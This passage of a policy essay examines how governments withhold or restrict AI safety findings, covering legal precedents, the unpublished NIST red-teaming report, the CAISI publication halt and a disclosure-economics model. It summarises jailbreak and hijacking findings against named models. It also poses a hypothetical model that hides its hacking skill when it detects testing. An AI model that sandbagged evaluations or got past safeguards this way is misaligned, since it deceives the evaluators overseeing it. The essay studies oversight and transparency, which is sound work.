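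Secrecy also slowed other inventors. Among firms without those contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than secret patents filed in 1940. The gap came mainly from citations by inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so secrecy seems to have prevented some follow-up work for a short period. Gross also looked at sales, using product catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont. Words that first appeared in secret chemical patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but not from later ones.

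The orders also seem to have kept the inventions out of print. New technical terms from secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. This evidence does not show whether foreign spies got the inventions by other routes.

The study is good evidence that even temporary secrecy can redirect research for more than a decade. It is weaker evidence of how much invention the country lost, because some firms may have kept inventing but stopped patenting, and Gross could not determine the total effect. It also measures the harm from delaying useful products, such as a new kind of radar, while the most important harm in AI safety is that people keep using a dangerous product because a warning about it was kept secret.

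### Export controls and fundamental research

US export law covers knowledge as well as goods. The Commerce Department keeps a list of technology with both civil and military uses, and the State Department keeps another for weapons. Anyone who wants to send listed technology abroad must work out whether they need a licence and, if so, apply for one. They may also need one to explain the technology to a foreign colleague in the United States, which the law treats as a "deemed export". The control lasts as long as the technology stays on the list. An applicant can appeal a refusal within the Commerce Department, but Congress has exempted most of these decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a lawsuit generally needs a constitutional argument.

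The controls rarely stop publication, because the Commerce rules do not cover most technology that is already public. They matter more before publication, when researchers want to discuss unfinished work. The rules also cover some technology for developing intrusion software, but exempt the disclosure of vulnerabilities to those who can fix them.

Universities also rely on an exemption for fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. It dates from the Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a directive better known as NSDD-189. Under the directive, the products of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If a federally funded project needs secrecy, the agency should classify it, and should consider doing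 so before awarding the money. The administration adopted this policy after a National Academy of Sciences study concluded that universities were a minor source of the technology reaching the Soviet Union.

The directive ends with an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", which could include the export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its covering memorandum left a loophole for further controls. The export rules now contain their own exemption. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that, to qualify, researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A professor who lets a sponsor veto her papers may therefore lose the right to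 discuss the work freely with her foreign students.

The directive is still policy, but Mayer Brown describes growing pressure on it, mostly because of China. Congress did not enact a proposal that would have made universities track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left. The White House's August 2026 strategy proposes automated security checks on grant applications and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. These measures target foreign partners and do not censor results, but they give agencies more reasons to refuse or end a grant.

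### Prior restraint

The government faces a much higher barrier when it tries to stop a private person from publishing a finding they already have. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), it tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The *Times* began publishing on June 13, but temporary court orders then halted its publication for about two weeks. On June 30 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for the newspapers. It upheld an appeals court's refusal to stop the *Washington Post* and reversed another appeals court, which had sent the *Times* case back for more hearings.

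The Court's short unsigned opinion held that there is a heavy presumption against any prior restraint and that the government had not justified this one. All nine justices wrote separately, so the case produced no single test. In a well-known opinion, Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed a restraint only if disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. Several justices in the majority stressed that Congress had not authorised such an injunction. Justice Byron White suggested that the government might prosecute the newspapers afterwards, so the decision gives publishers much less protection against prosecution than against an injunction.

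In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*, the government won a preliminary injunction to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and said that he had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The federal judge, Robert Warren, relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which authorises injunctions, and reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war.

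The magazine appealed. In September 1979, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information. The government then abandoned the case, the appeals court dismissed it without deciding the merits, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. The injunction had lasted about six months, and no higher court decided whether the government can treat a private citizen's own work as born secret.

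A finding that an AI model is dangerous would rarely meet Stewart's test, because the harm would depend on what other people did with it. A working method for a devastating cyberattack might come closer to meeting it. But the *Progressive* case shows that a court order is of little use if several people can find the same information independently.

### The cryptography dispute

In the 1970s university researchers began to invent strong codes, in a field whose experts had mostly worked for the government. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that its conferences and journals might be breaking weapons export laws, which covered cryptography. He wrote as a private member, but reporters soon found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own.

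The letter had no legal force, but it frightened people. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology paused mailing a paper on RSA, an encryption method that later became a standard. At a symposium that October, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented two papers on behalf of his students, after a university lawyer advised that a tenured professor could better withstand prosecution. Nobody was prosecuted for the talks.

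In spring 1978 the government used a real legal power when it imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had tried to patent. His university protested, and the government withdrew the order within weeks. According to the online encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*, the inventors of the Phasorphone, a device for disguising voices on the telephone, also got an order withdrawn that year after going to the press. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to make private scientists get an export licence before disclosing their cryptographic ideas.

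The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion, arguing in a 1979 speech that open research in cryptography could damage national security and calling for some limits. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, that it would leave part of his project for the NSA to fund. He objected because he feared the agency could then classify his work.

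A study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a compromise in February 1981. Authors would send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. If an author and the agency disagreed, a small advisory committee would give its opinion. The scheme was voluntary, so authors could publish even if the agency or the committee objected. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he opposed any such restraint.

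The government's legal position weakened further in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed, 2 to 1, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. That September, the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the appeals court sent the case back without a new ruling. The district court dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. The panel's opinion has no force as precedent, though people often cite it as a binding victory for publishing code. A different appeals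 court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, and that decision still stands.

Unlike many AI safety researchers, cryptographers could do important work with little more than pencil, paper and a modest computer, and most worked at universities that were ready to defend them. A tester who needs a company's unreleased model can lose access to it before she has anything to publish. The cryptography dispute is nevertheless the closest precedent for AI safety research. It was doubtful that courts would uphold the powers that could have bound private researchers, and the government backed down when it used them, but an unofficial letter still changed who was willing to give a talk.

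### One finding, four researchers

A hypothetical case shows how the powers differ. A test shows that an American AI model hides its skill at finding software flaws whenever it detects that it is being tested. The report on the test includes this conclusion and the prompts that bring out the skill, and those prompts might help an attacker.

If a civil servant at CAISI wrote the report, her superiors can withhold it. An official with the authority could also classify the prompts as information about a vulnerability, but to classify the conclusion too, the official would first have to describe the damage it would do. If nothing in the report is classified and she publishes it without permission, she is more likely to lose her job than go to prison, and her rights as a public employee are limited. Publishing could still be a crime if the report reveals the company's confidential business information.

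An academic with a federal grant who ran the same test on the public version of the model is much freer to publish. Under NSDD-189, the agency should control her results only by classifying them or under a statute. If she has not accepted any restriction on publication, she does not need permission. But the classification order also applies to grantees, so if she believes the prompts should be secret, she must protect them and send them to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify them.

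A contractor with a clearance who works in the new classified testing process has the least freedom. His results may be classified from the start, and he may need prepublication review even to state that the model hides its skill. He can challenge a classification internally, but the procedure in the order excludes documents he must submit for prepublication review. If he publishes anyway, the government can take away his clearance, claim any profits under *Snepp* and perhaps prosecute him.

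These powers largely do not cover an employee of the company that built the model if she has no clearance and no government contract. The order of June 2026 sets up a framework for government access to models up to 30 days before release, which Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes is voluntary. The order also disclaims any power to require licences or advance clearance for models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. A court would probably refuse a government request to stop her from publishing. Her main obstacle is the confidentiality agreement with her employer, and a government that wants to silence her can instead put pressure on the company, for example with export controls like those it imposed on Anthropic's models in 2026.

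Britain relies more openly on criminal law. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose anything about their security or intelligence work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. Ministers can extend this rule to other people by written notice, and could apply it to a UK AISI tester who works closely with GCHQ. For other civil servants and government contractors, the disclosure generally has to be damaging and to concern a protected subject such as defence or international relations. Disclosing that a commercial chatbot deceives its users would often fall outside the act, though the tester could still lose her job. The maximum sentence for most of these offences is two years. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords held that a former intelligence officer could not use the public interest as a defence for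 his disclosures.

The British act would usually not cover the academic or the company employee either, unless an official had given them the finding. But British courts have been more willing than American ones to stop publication in advance. From 1986 to 1988 the government used injunctions to keep newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former intelligence officer Peter Wright. The injunctions remained in force for more than a year after the book went on sale in the United States, and the European Court of Human Rights later held that keeping them in place after the American publication had violated the newspapers' freedom of expression.

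## Findings withheld by government AI institutes

In the American cases in this section, officials simply did not publish the government's own work, and no injunction or secrecy order has been reported. Withholding work this way often leaves no public document, so the evidence is uneven. Web pages and dated letters establish some of the events, but most claims about why officials acted come from anonymous sources.

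Withholding is total when a government publishes nothing, selective when it publishes some findings but keeps back comparable ones, and editorial when it publishes a document with subjects or words removed.

### The red-teaming report of 2024

In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and try to make a system misbehave. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes two linked red-teaming exercises that Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises such tests, ran in the United States in autumn 2024. The first was part of ARIA, NIST's program for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. It was held online and open to any adult living in the country, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors and a film guide to reveal spoilers.

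The second exercise took place in person that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. The organisers picked testers from the 30 top scorers in the first exercise and divided them into two teams. The testers looked for failures in six categories of risk in products submitted by four companies. They also had to judge whether AI 600-1, NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, was useful for this kind of work.

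Testers found 139 new ways around AI systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 WIRED investigation. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Testers got other systems to disclose personal data or help with cyberattacks. They also found some categories in NIST's guidance too vague to use.

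NIST never published the report. The best evidence is a post called *unofficial publication* on a Williams College website, by a participant who helped write the report. The post confirms that the report documented the vulnerabilities and the testers' methods. The participant doesn't say why it was withheld, noting only that "it was January 2025" and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. The post is good evidence that the report existed and stayed unpublished, but it only hints at the motive.

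The direct evidence of motive comes from several anonymous people familiar with the matter, who told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If they are right, officials were guessing at what the new administration would dislike, and may have done so while Joe Biden was still president. That would be a chilling effect inside an agency, without an order from the new administration. The Department of Commerce and NIST did not comment.

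A former NIST staff member told WIRED that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, which suggests that the change of president was not the only cause. One participant suspected resistance to work touching on diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST may also have been reluctant because the report criticised its guidance.

In November 2025, well into Trump's term, NIST (2025) released a report on the ARIA pilot, which included red-teaming. This complicates the political explanation, because the administration did not suppress the whole program. But the ARIA pilot could have caused less embarrassment. It concerned meal plans and film spoilers, while the CAMLIS report described terrorist recruitment and leaked data in products from identifiable companies. In October 2025, Kennedy and colleagues named NIST as their partner in the ARIA pilot but still called their partner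 in the CAMLIS exercise "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

NIST withheld the entire CAMLIS report. Company representatives attended the exercise, so some of the people who could fix the flaws probably heard about them, but customers and other developers with similar products did not. Giving companies time to fix the flaws could have justified delaying publication by some months or removing the working attacks from the report. It can't explain why NIST had not published even the general conclusions when WIRED wrote about them ten months after the exercise.

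The government also lost something by withholding these findings. The administration's July 2025 AI plan called for much the same kind of testing, The Decoder notes, and ordered a revision of NIST's risk framework. About 40 testers had just spent two days finding out which parts of NIST's guidance did not work, and their results could have informed that revision.

### New instructions for research partners

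In March 2025, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, WIRED reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a revised cooperation agreement. The earlier version listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of partners. NIST removed all three terms and asked partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

The motive is clearer here because the administration has stated it. In its AI plan four months later, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, The Decoder reported. By June 2026, NIST was describing a research consortium that would focus on "AI innovation and adoption".

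This was editorial control over research questions rather than findings. Nobody has identified a finding that a partner withdrew because of the new wording, and a partner who disliked the terms could do the same research with other funding. However, the change was less open than publishing a new remit, because the agreement went to the partners and the public learned of it from a magazine. Someone reading a partner's paper a year later might not know that its author had received new priorities.

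The practical effect depends on how partners interpret the wording. A team that tests whether models help with cyberattacks could continue under the label "security", but one that studies whether a model treats women and men differently would have had more reason to wonder whether it was still welcome.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, is the legal background to the next case. Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version because he didn't want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced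 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency a job that overlapped with CAISI's. They had 60 days to set up the classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stressed how much the order built around voluntary early access to models, including benchmarks that the NSA would administer in secret.

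The order also lets the NSA's director decide when it is appropriate to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers, as Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, pointed out in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026). A company might therefore not learn everything the government found about its own model. An academic studying a weakness the government had found would be even less likely to be told about it.

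There are good reasons to classify part of this work. The NSA knows about attacks it can't discuss, and a detailed public test would show attackers which defences the government has failed to check. But a score such as "this model completes half of the attacks we tried" reveals far less, and CAISI had been publishing such scores about Chinese models, apparently without objection.

### The removed announcement and the halt

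The first visible sign of trouble came before the order, when a NIST announcement disappeared from the agency's website. NIST had announced CAISI's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, but the page was gone by May 11. Courtney Rozen of Reuters found an error message at the address, which later led to CAISI's general website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately explain the removal, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The announcement was also missing from NIST's list of AI news in late June.

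The removal is well documented, but the reason for it rests on anonymous sources. They told the Wall Street Journal, in a story the Hindustan Times carried, that White House officials wanted the announcement taken down while they completed the executive order. This is plausible, since an announcement that CAISI would test unreleased models might have looked awkward beside an order giving similar work to others. The removal hid no safety finding, and it kept almost nothing else secret because Reuters and other outlets had already reported the agreements.

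In the same story, published on June 9, unnamed sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. The sources added that CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She said on the record that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work to protect Americans.

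One possible explanation is security. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that AI could carry out serious cyberattacks, and security officials wanted more say over who learned what about such models. A pause while three agencies worked out common rules would be a reasonable precaution, particularly if it ended when the rules were ready.

Some officials gave the Journal a different explanation. They thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model testing. These officials also resented an order that told a new group to do what CAISI already did. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Meanwhile, OpenAI was talking to officials about preserving CAISI's powers, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, warned that too much testing by anyone could slow the industry.

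Later events are consistent with a contest. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A White House national security memo from early June had also omitted CAISI from its section on AI threats. However, officials who sincerely considered a civilian testing body a security risk would also have excluded it from both.

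Both explanations can be true, since an official can believe that secrecy protects the country and also enjoy the influence it brings him. None of the anonymous sources described a halted report that contained details an attacker could use, or said that the White House was hiding a particular embarrassing result. The evidence for a bureaucratic motive is therefore somewhat better than the evidence for a cover-up, but all of it is second-hand.

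Members of both parties objected. Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on June 26, and his office published the letter four days later under the title *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Much of his argument was about competition. He wrote that CAISI had published its research on DeepSeek's flaws so that researchers, developers and businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese products, and that open findings benefit future researchers.

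On August 13 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what had justified blocking the assessments and removing the announcement. Khanna gave him until September 1 to reply (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). In November the White House still did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

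### What CAISI published after the halt

Khanna also wrote that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. This seems to contradict his first complaint, because it implies that CAISI was still publishing some evaluations.

CAISI has published assessments of two Chinese models since the reported halt. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), is dated July 8, a month after the halt. The report also quotes the developer's market value as of July 17, so it can't have appeared in its present form before then. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23 and updated it on August 12.

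Both reports give specific findings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, but resisted hijacking attempts better than other open-weight models. The joint team tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

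These reports also include American models for comparison. On a test of building software attacks, with some of the companies' safeguards switched off, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Readers can therefore see which models could do the most damage if hackers used them. Since the reported halt, though, CAISI does not seem to have published an assessment devoted to an American model.

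The halt was therefore narrower in practice than the first reports suggested. The White House may have exempted Chinese models, lifted the ban and reimposed it, or approved the two reports one at a time, but no official has said. The absence of new assessments in June proves little by itself, because CAISI did not publish them often. Its evaluations of DeepSeek's models, for example, came out in September 2025 and May 2026.

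It is also uncertain whether the halt still holds. The Associated Press wrote on November 8 that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad for the whole period since June, given the July reports, but it may well be right about the months after August. In late November the newest assessment on the center's page at NIST was still the one of GLM-5.2, though the page is incomplete because it omits the later Kimi K3 report. NIST itself continued to publish work on methods. In August, ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) announced a draft guide to designing AI tests.

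On this evidence, the withholding depended on the model's nationality. There is a security argument for this distinction. The maker of an open-weight model can't recall copies people have already downloaded, so a public warning may be the only way to reach their users. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a flaw privately. CAISI's agreements with American companies may also restrict what it publishes about their models.

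But cyber risk alone doesn't explain the pattern. Reporting that GLM-5.2 will help build attacks also tells attackers which model to use, and they can download it the same day. If officials accepted that risk for a Chinese model, they need another reason to withhold a bare conclusion about an American one.

CAISI's publications on China may have served a political purpose as well as a technical one. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Lutnick as saying the report made clear "that American AI dominates". In May 2026 CAISI reported that the gap between Chinese and American models was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that an independent index showed it roughly constant. Two tests can give different results without bias in either, and the article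 does not show that CAISI's results were wrong.

CAISI has also published unflattering results that were not limited to Chinese models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published before the halt, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents and succeeded at least once against all 13 frontier models. It reports that some models were much more vulnerable than others but doesn't name them.

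### The missing section on propaganda

Khanna was right that Communist Party talking points had disappeared as a subject from CAISI's reports. Under the administration's AI plan, CAISI was to study whether Chinese models repeat them and publish the results "as appropriate". Its 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as the American comparison models. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only hacking.

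The halt probably did not cause this. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, more than a month before the reported instruction. The Decoder lists hacking, software, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning as its subjects, but not censorship. Khanna relied on press reports for his claim that CAISI had stopped publishing such findings, and his letter offers no evidence that CAISI ran the tests and hid the results.

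That gap in the evidence makes the case hard to classify. If CAISI tested for propaganda and cut the section, it made an editorial decision to withhold findings. If it stopped testing, it had no finding to withhold, but it changed its research agenda without announcing the change. An answer to Khanna's fourth question, whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, would have helped to show which happened.

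The motive is unknown. The usual suspicion, that the administration was protecting American companies, does not fit, because it would then want the public to know that Chinese models repeat propaganda. A small staff with urgent work on cyberattacks might have dropped the subject, or someone might have wanted to avoid offending Beijing, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

### The undisclosed testing framework

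By the beginning of August, the White House had finalised a framework for the classified testing of frontier models that the June order called for, but it did not publish the framework. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose it. He called the process "productive".

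The framework contains the rules people would need to interpret a safety finding, though it is not one itself. If those rules were public and the government reviewed a model without commenting, readers would know whether the silence meant that the model had passed, that the reviewers had looked only at hacking, or that they never publish anything. A government could publish the rules and still keep every individual result secret.

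In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework. They ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards, structure and operation of the reviews. They also argued that smaller developers and those who release open models are at a disadvantage if only the largest companies know what the government expects.

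The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration about them in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, sent the letter of refusal.

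This is the best documented of the American cases. The requesters can cite a lawsuit, an agreement and a written refusal from a named office, whereas the instruction to CAISI is known only through anonymous sources. Almost all of the framework has been withheld from the public, though the companies that submit models presumably know at least some of it.

There is less evidence about motive. Hiding the test questions is defensible, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass without making it safer. That reason doesn't apply to the list of risks under review or the rules for reporting results. The same office reportedly stopped CAISI's assessments and later refused to release the framework, which suggests a general preference for secrecy more than an attempt to hide one result.

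### British practice

UK AISI publishes a good deal, but it too withholds some of its work from the public, sharing it only with government agencies and the companies concerned. Its treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 shows what it will disclose about a leading American model.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. The institute also found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, after six hours of work by experts. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version to check. The institute's inability to confirm the fix also became public.

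A hospital or a bank can use this information even without the jailbreak itself. It knows that the safeguards failed, roughly how much effort it took to break them, and that no government tester has confirmed the repair. CAISI had long-standing access to OpenAI's models and may have found similar flaws, but it has published no comparable account of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

UK AISI publishes only some of its findings by design, and much of what it withholds is probably dangerous detail, which is the easiest kind of secrecy to justify. Outsiders can't confirm this because they can't compare the published findings with the full set. No one has publicly reported that British ministers ordered a general halt like the one described in Washington, though a quiet instruction about a single report would be much harder to detect.

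Britain's openness has also carried little political risk so far, because the findings that have drawn the most attention concern American and Chinese models. If OpenAI has to repair a safeguard, that does little harm to a British minister. A better test of whether the institute is free to publish would be a finding that a British system the government had just promoted, or bought for the health service, was dangerous.

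## What outsiders can infer from missing reports

When an AI institute withholds a report, outsiders can sometimes learn something from its absence. How much they learn depends on what they know about the institute's testing and its rules for publishing. Economists worked out this logic by studying sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Much of it also applies to governments, with some important exceptions.

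### Why silence can be bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. He may state it exactly, vaguely or not at all, but he may not lie. If he says that there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

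Every seller with something in the box therefore gains by disclosing it. In what economists call unravelling, sellers with the best goods disclose first, and buyers then think less of those who stay silent. This gives the next-best sellers a reason to disclose too, and so on until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

Milgrom (1981) got the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about his product but cannot misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so his best strategy is to disclose everything relevant to their decision.

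If this reasoning held for AI testing, secrecy would fail. Everyone would know that the institute had a result on a given model and would assume from its silence that the result was the worst possible. An institute with a mildly bad result would publish it to avoid that suspicion.

Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer can check even a claim like "I have reported everything I know", so the salesman can't conceal anything without the buyer noticing. Milgrom called this assumption extreme and suggested that later work could make the amount of data random and impossible to verify.

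### How a bad result can hide

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One reason is that investors don't know whether a manager has any information. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) describes how this works. A seller with bad news stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish him from a seller who has no news and can't prove it. Buyers therefore offer both the same price, which is too high for the seller with bad news and too low for the other.

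*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* has an example closer to AI testing, in which a seller's test of his product is occasionally inconclusive. He announces a good result but says nothing after a bad one, letting buyers think that the test may have been inconclusive.

### Which assumptions fail for a government institute

The assumption that fails most clearly is that everyone knows the evidence exists. Under the undisclosed American testing framework, outsiders may not know that a model was reviewed. Even when they know about a test, it may have produced no evidence because the company ended access too early or the test was faulty.

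Grossman also assumed that buyers could check every statement at no cost. Outsiders can rerun many tests on an open-weight model, but hardly anyone can check a result from testing an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off.

His seller could also disclose for free, whereas an institute may help attackers or break an agreement with a company by disclosing. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive a moderate cost if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. The paper treats a sender who lacks information as facing an infinite disclosure cost, which puts Dye's theory and the older cost theories into one model. It also fits a version of the model to managers' earnings forecasts. It finds that managers disclosed a good deal of bad news, and attributes this to costs that vary and that investors cannot see.

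An AI institute probably has more reason to withhold a report when the danger it describes is greater, because the worst findings tend to contain the most hazardous details. A missing report would then be evidence of danger even if every official wanted to be candid.

The incentives differ too. An apple seller who stays silent gets a lower price, but an institute may keep its budget however suspicious its readers become. Without some penalty for silence, it has little reason to disclose its evidence. Buyers also know that the seller wants a high price, while readers may not know what a government wants. A government may prefer to play down the dangers of domestic models and play up those of foreign ones.

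### A worked example

All the numbers in the rest of this section are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate for a real institute.

Suppose 20% of models are dangerous, and an institute gets a conclusive result on 80% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones. It always publishes safe results and withholds dangerous ones with probability *w*. Readers know *w* and see either a report or no report.

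Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. The institute gets conclusive results on 160 of the dangerous models and 640 of the safe ones. It has nothing to publish on the remaining 40 dangerous and 160 safe models.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a model is dangerous when there is no report on it. We divide the probability that a model is both dangerous and unreported by the probability that it is unreported:

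P(danger | silence) = (0.04 + 0.16*w*) / (0.20 + 0.16*w*)

The 0.04 represents dangerous models on which the institute got no conclusive result, and 0.16*w* represents dangerous models whose results it withheld. The 0.20 represents all models without a conclusive result.

| Publication policy | Reports published | Dangerous share of reports | Models without a report | Dangerous share of models without a report |
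|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything (*w* = 0) | 800 | 20% | 200 | 20% |
| Withhold half of dangerous results (*w* = 0.5) | 720 | 11% | 280 | 43% |
| Withhold all dangerous results (*w* = 1) | 640 | 0% | 360 | 56% |
| Publish nothing | 0 | no reports | 1,000 | 20% |

If the institute publishes every conclusive result, readers learn nothing about a model's safety from a missing report, because dangerous and safe models are equally likely to produce an inconclusive test. As the institute withholds more dangerous results, the published record looks better, but a larger share of the unreported models are dangerous. An institute that wants models to look safe does best by withholding every dangerous result (*w* = 1), because readers who see no report put the probability of danger at 56%, whereas they would put it at 100% if they saw the dangerous result.

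The formula does not depend on why the institute withholds results. If the institute withholds every dangerous result because the details would help terrorists, silence still implies a 56% chance of danger.

The fewer conclusive results an institute gets, the more easily it can withhold some without outsiders noticing. If it had results on 95% of models and *w* = 1, a missing report would imply an 83% chance that the model is dangerous. If it had results on only half of them, the chance would be 33%. Cutting a testing body's budget therefore makes it easier for its superiors to withhold results unnoticed, even if nobody intended this.

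A government that wants a rival's models to look bad reverses the policy, publishing every dangerous result and withholding every safe one. Of the 1,000 models, 840 then have no report, and only 40 of those are dangerous. A foreign model with no report from the institute would therefore have a 5% chance of being dangerous, while a domestic one could have a 56% chance.

### Selective withholding and a total halt

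When an institute stops publishing altogether, as CAISI reportedly did for a time in 2026, the probability of danger given silence returns to 20%, because the institute would have been silent whatever it found. The same is true of its silence about domestic models if the halt openly covers only those. This holds only if the halt is unrelated to the results. If a minister orders a halt the week after a dangerous finding reaches him, outsiders can learn something from the timing.

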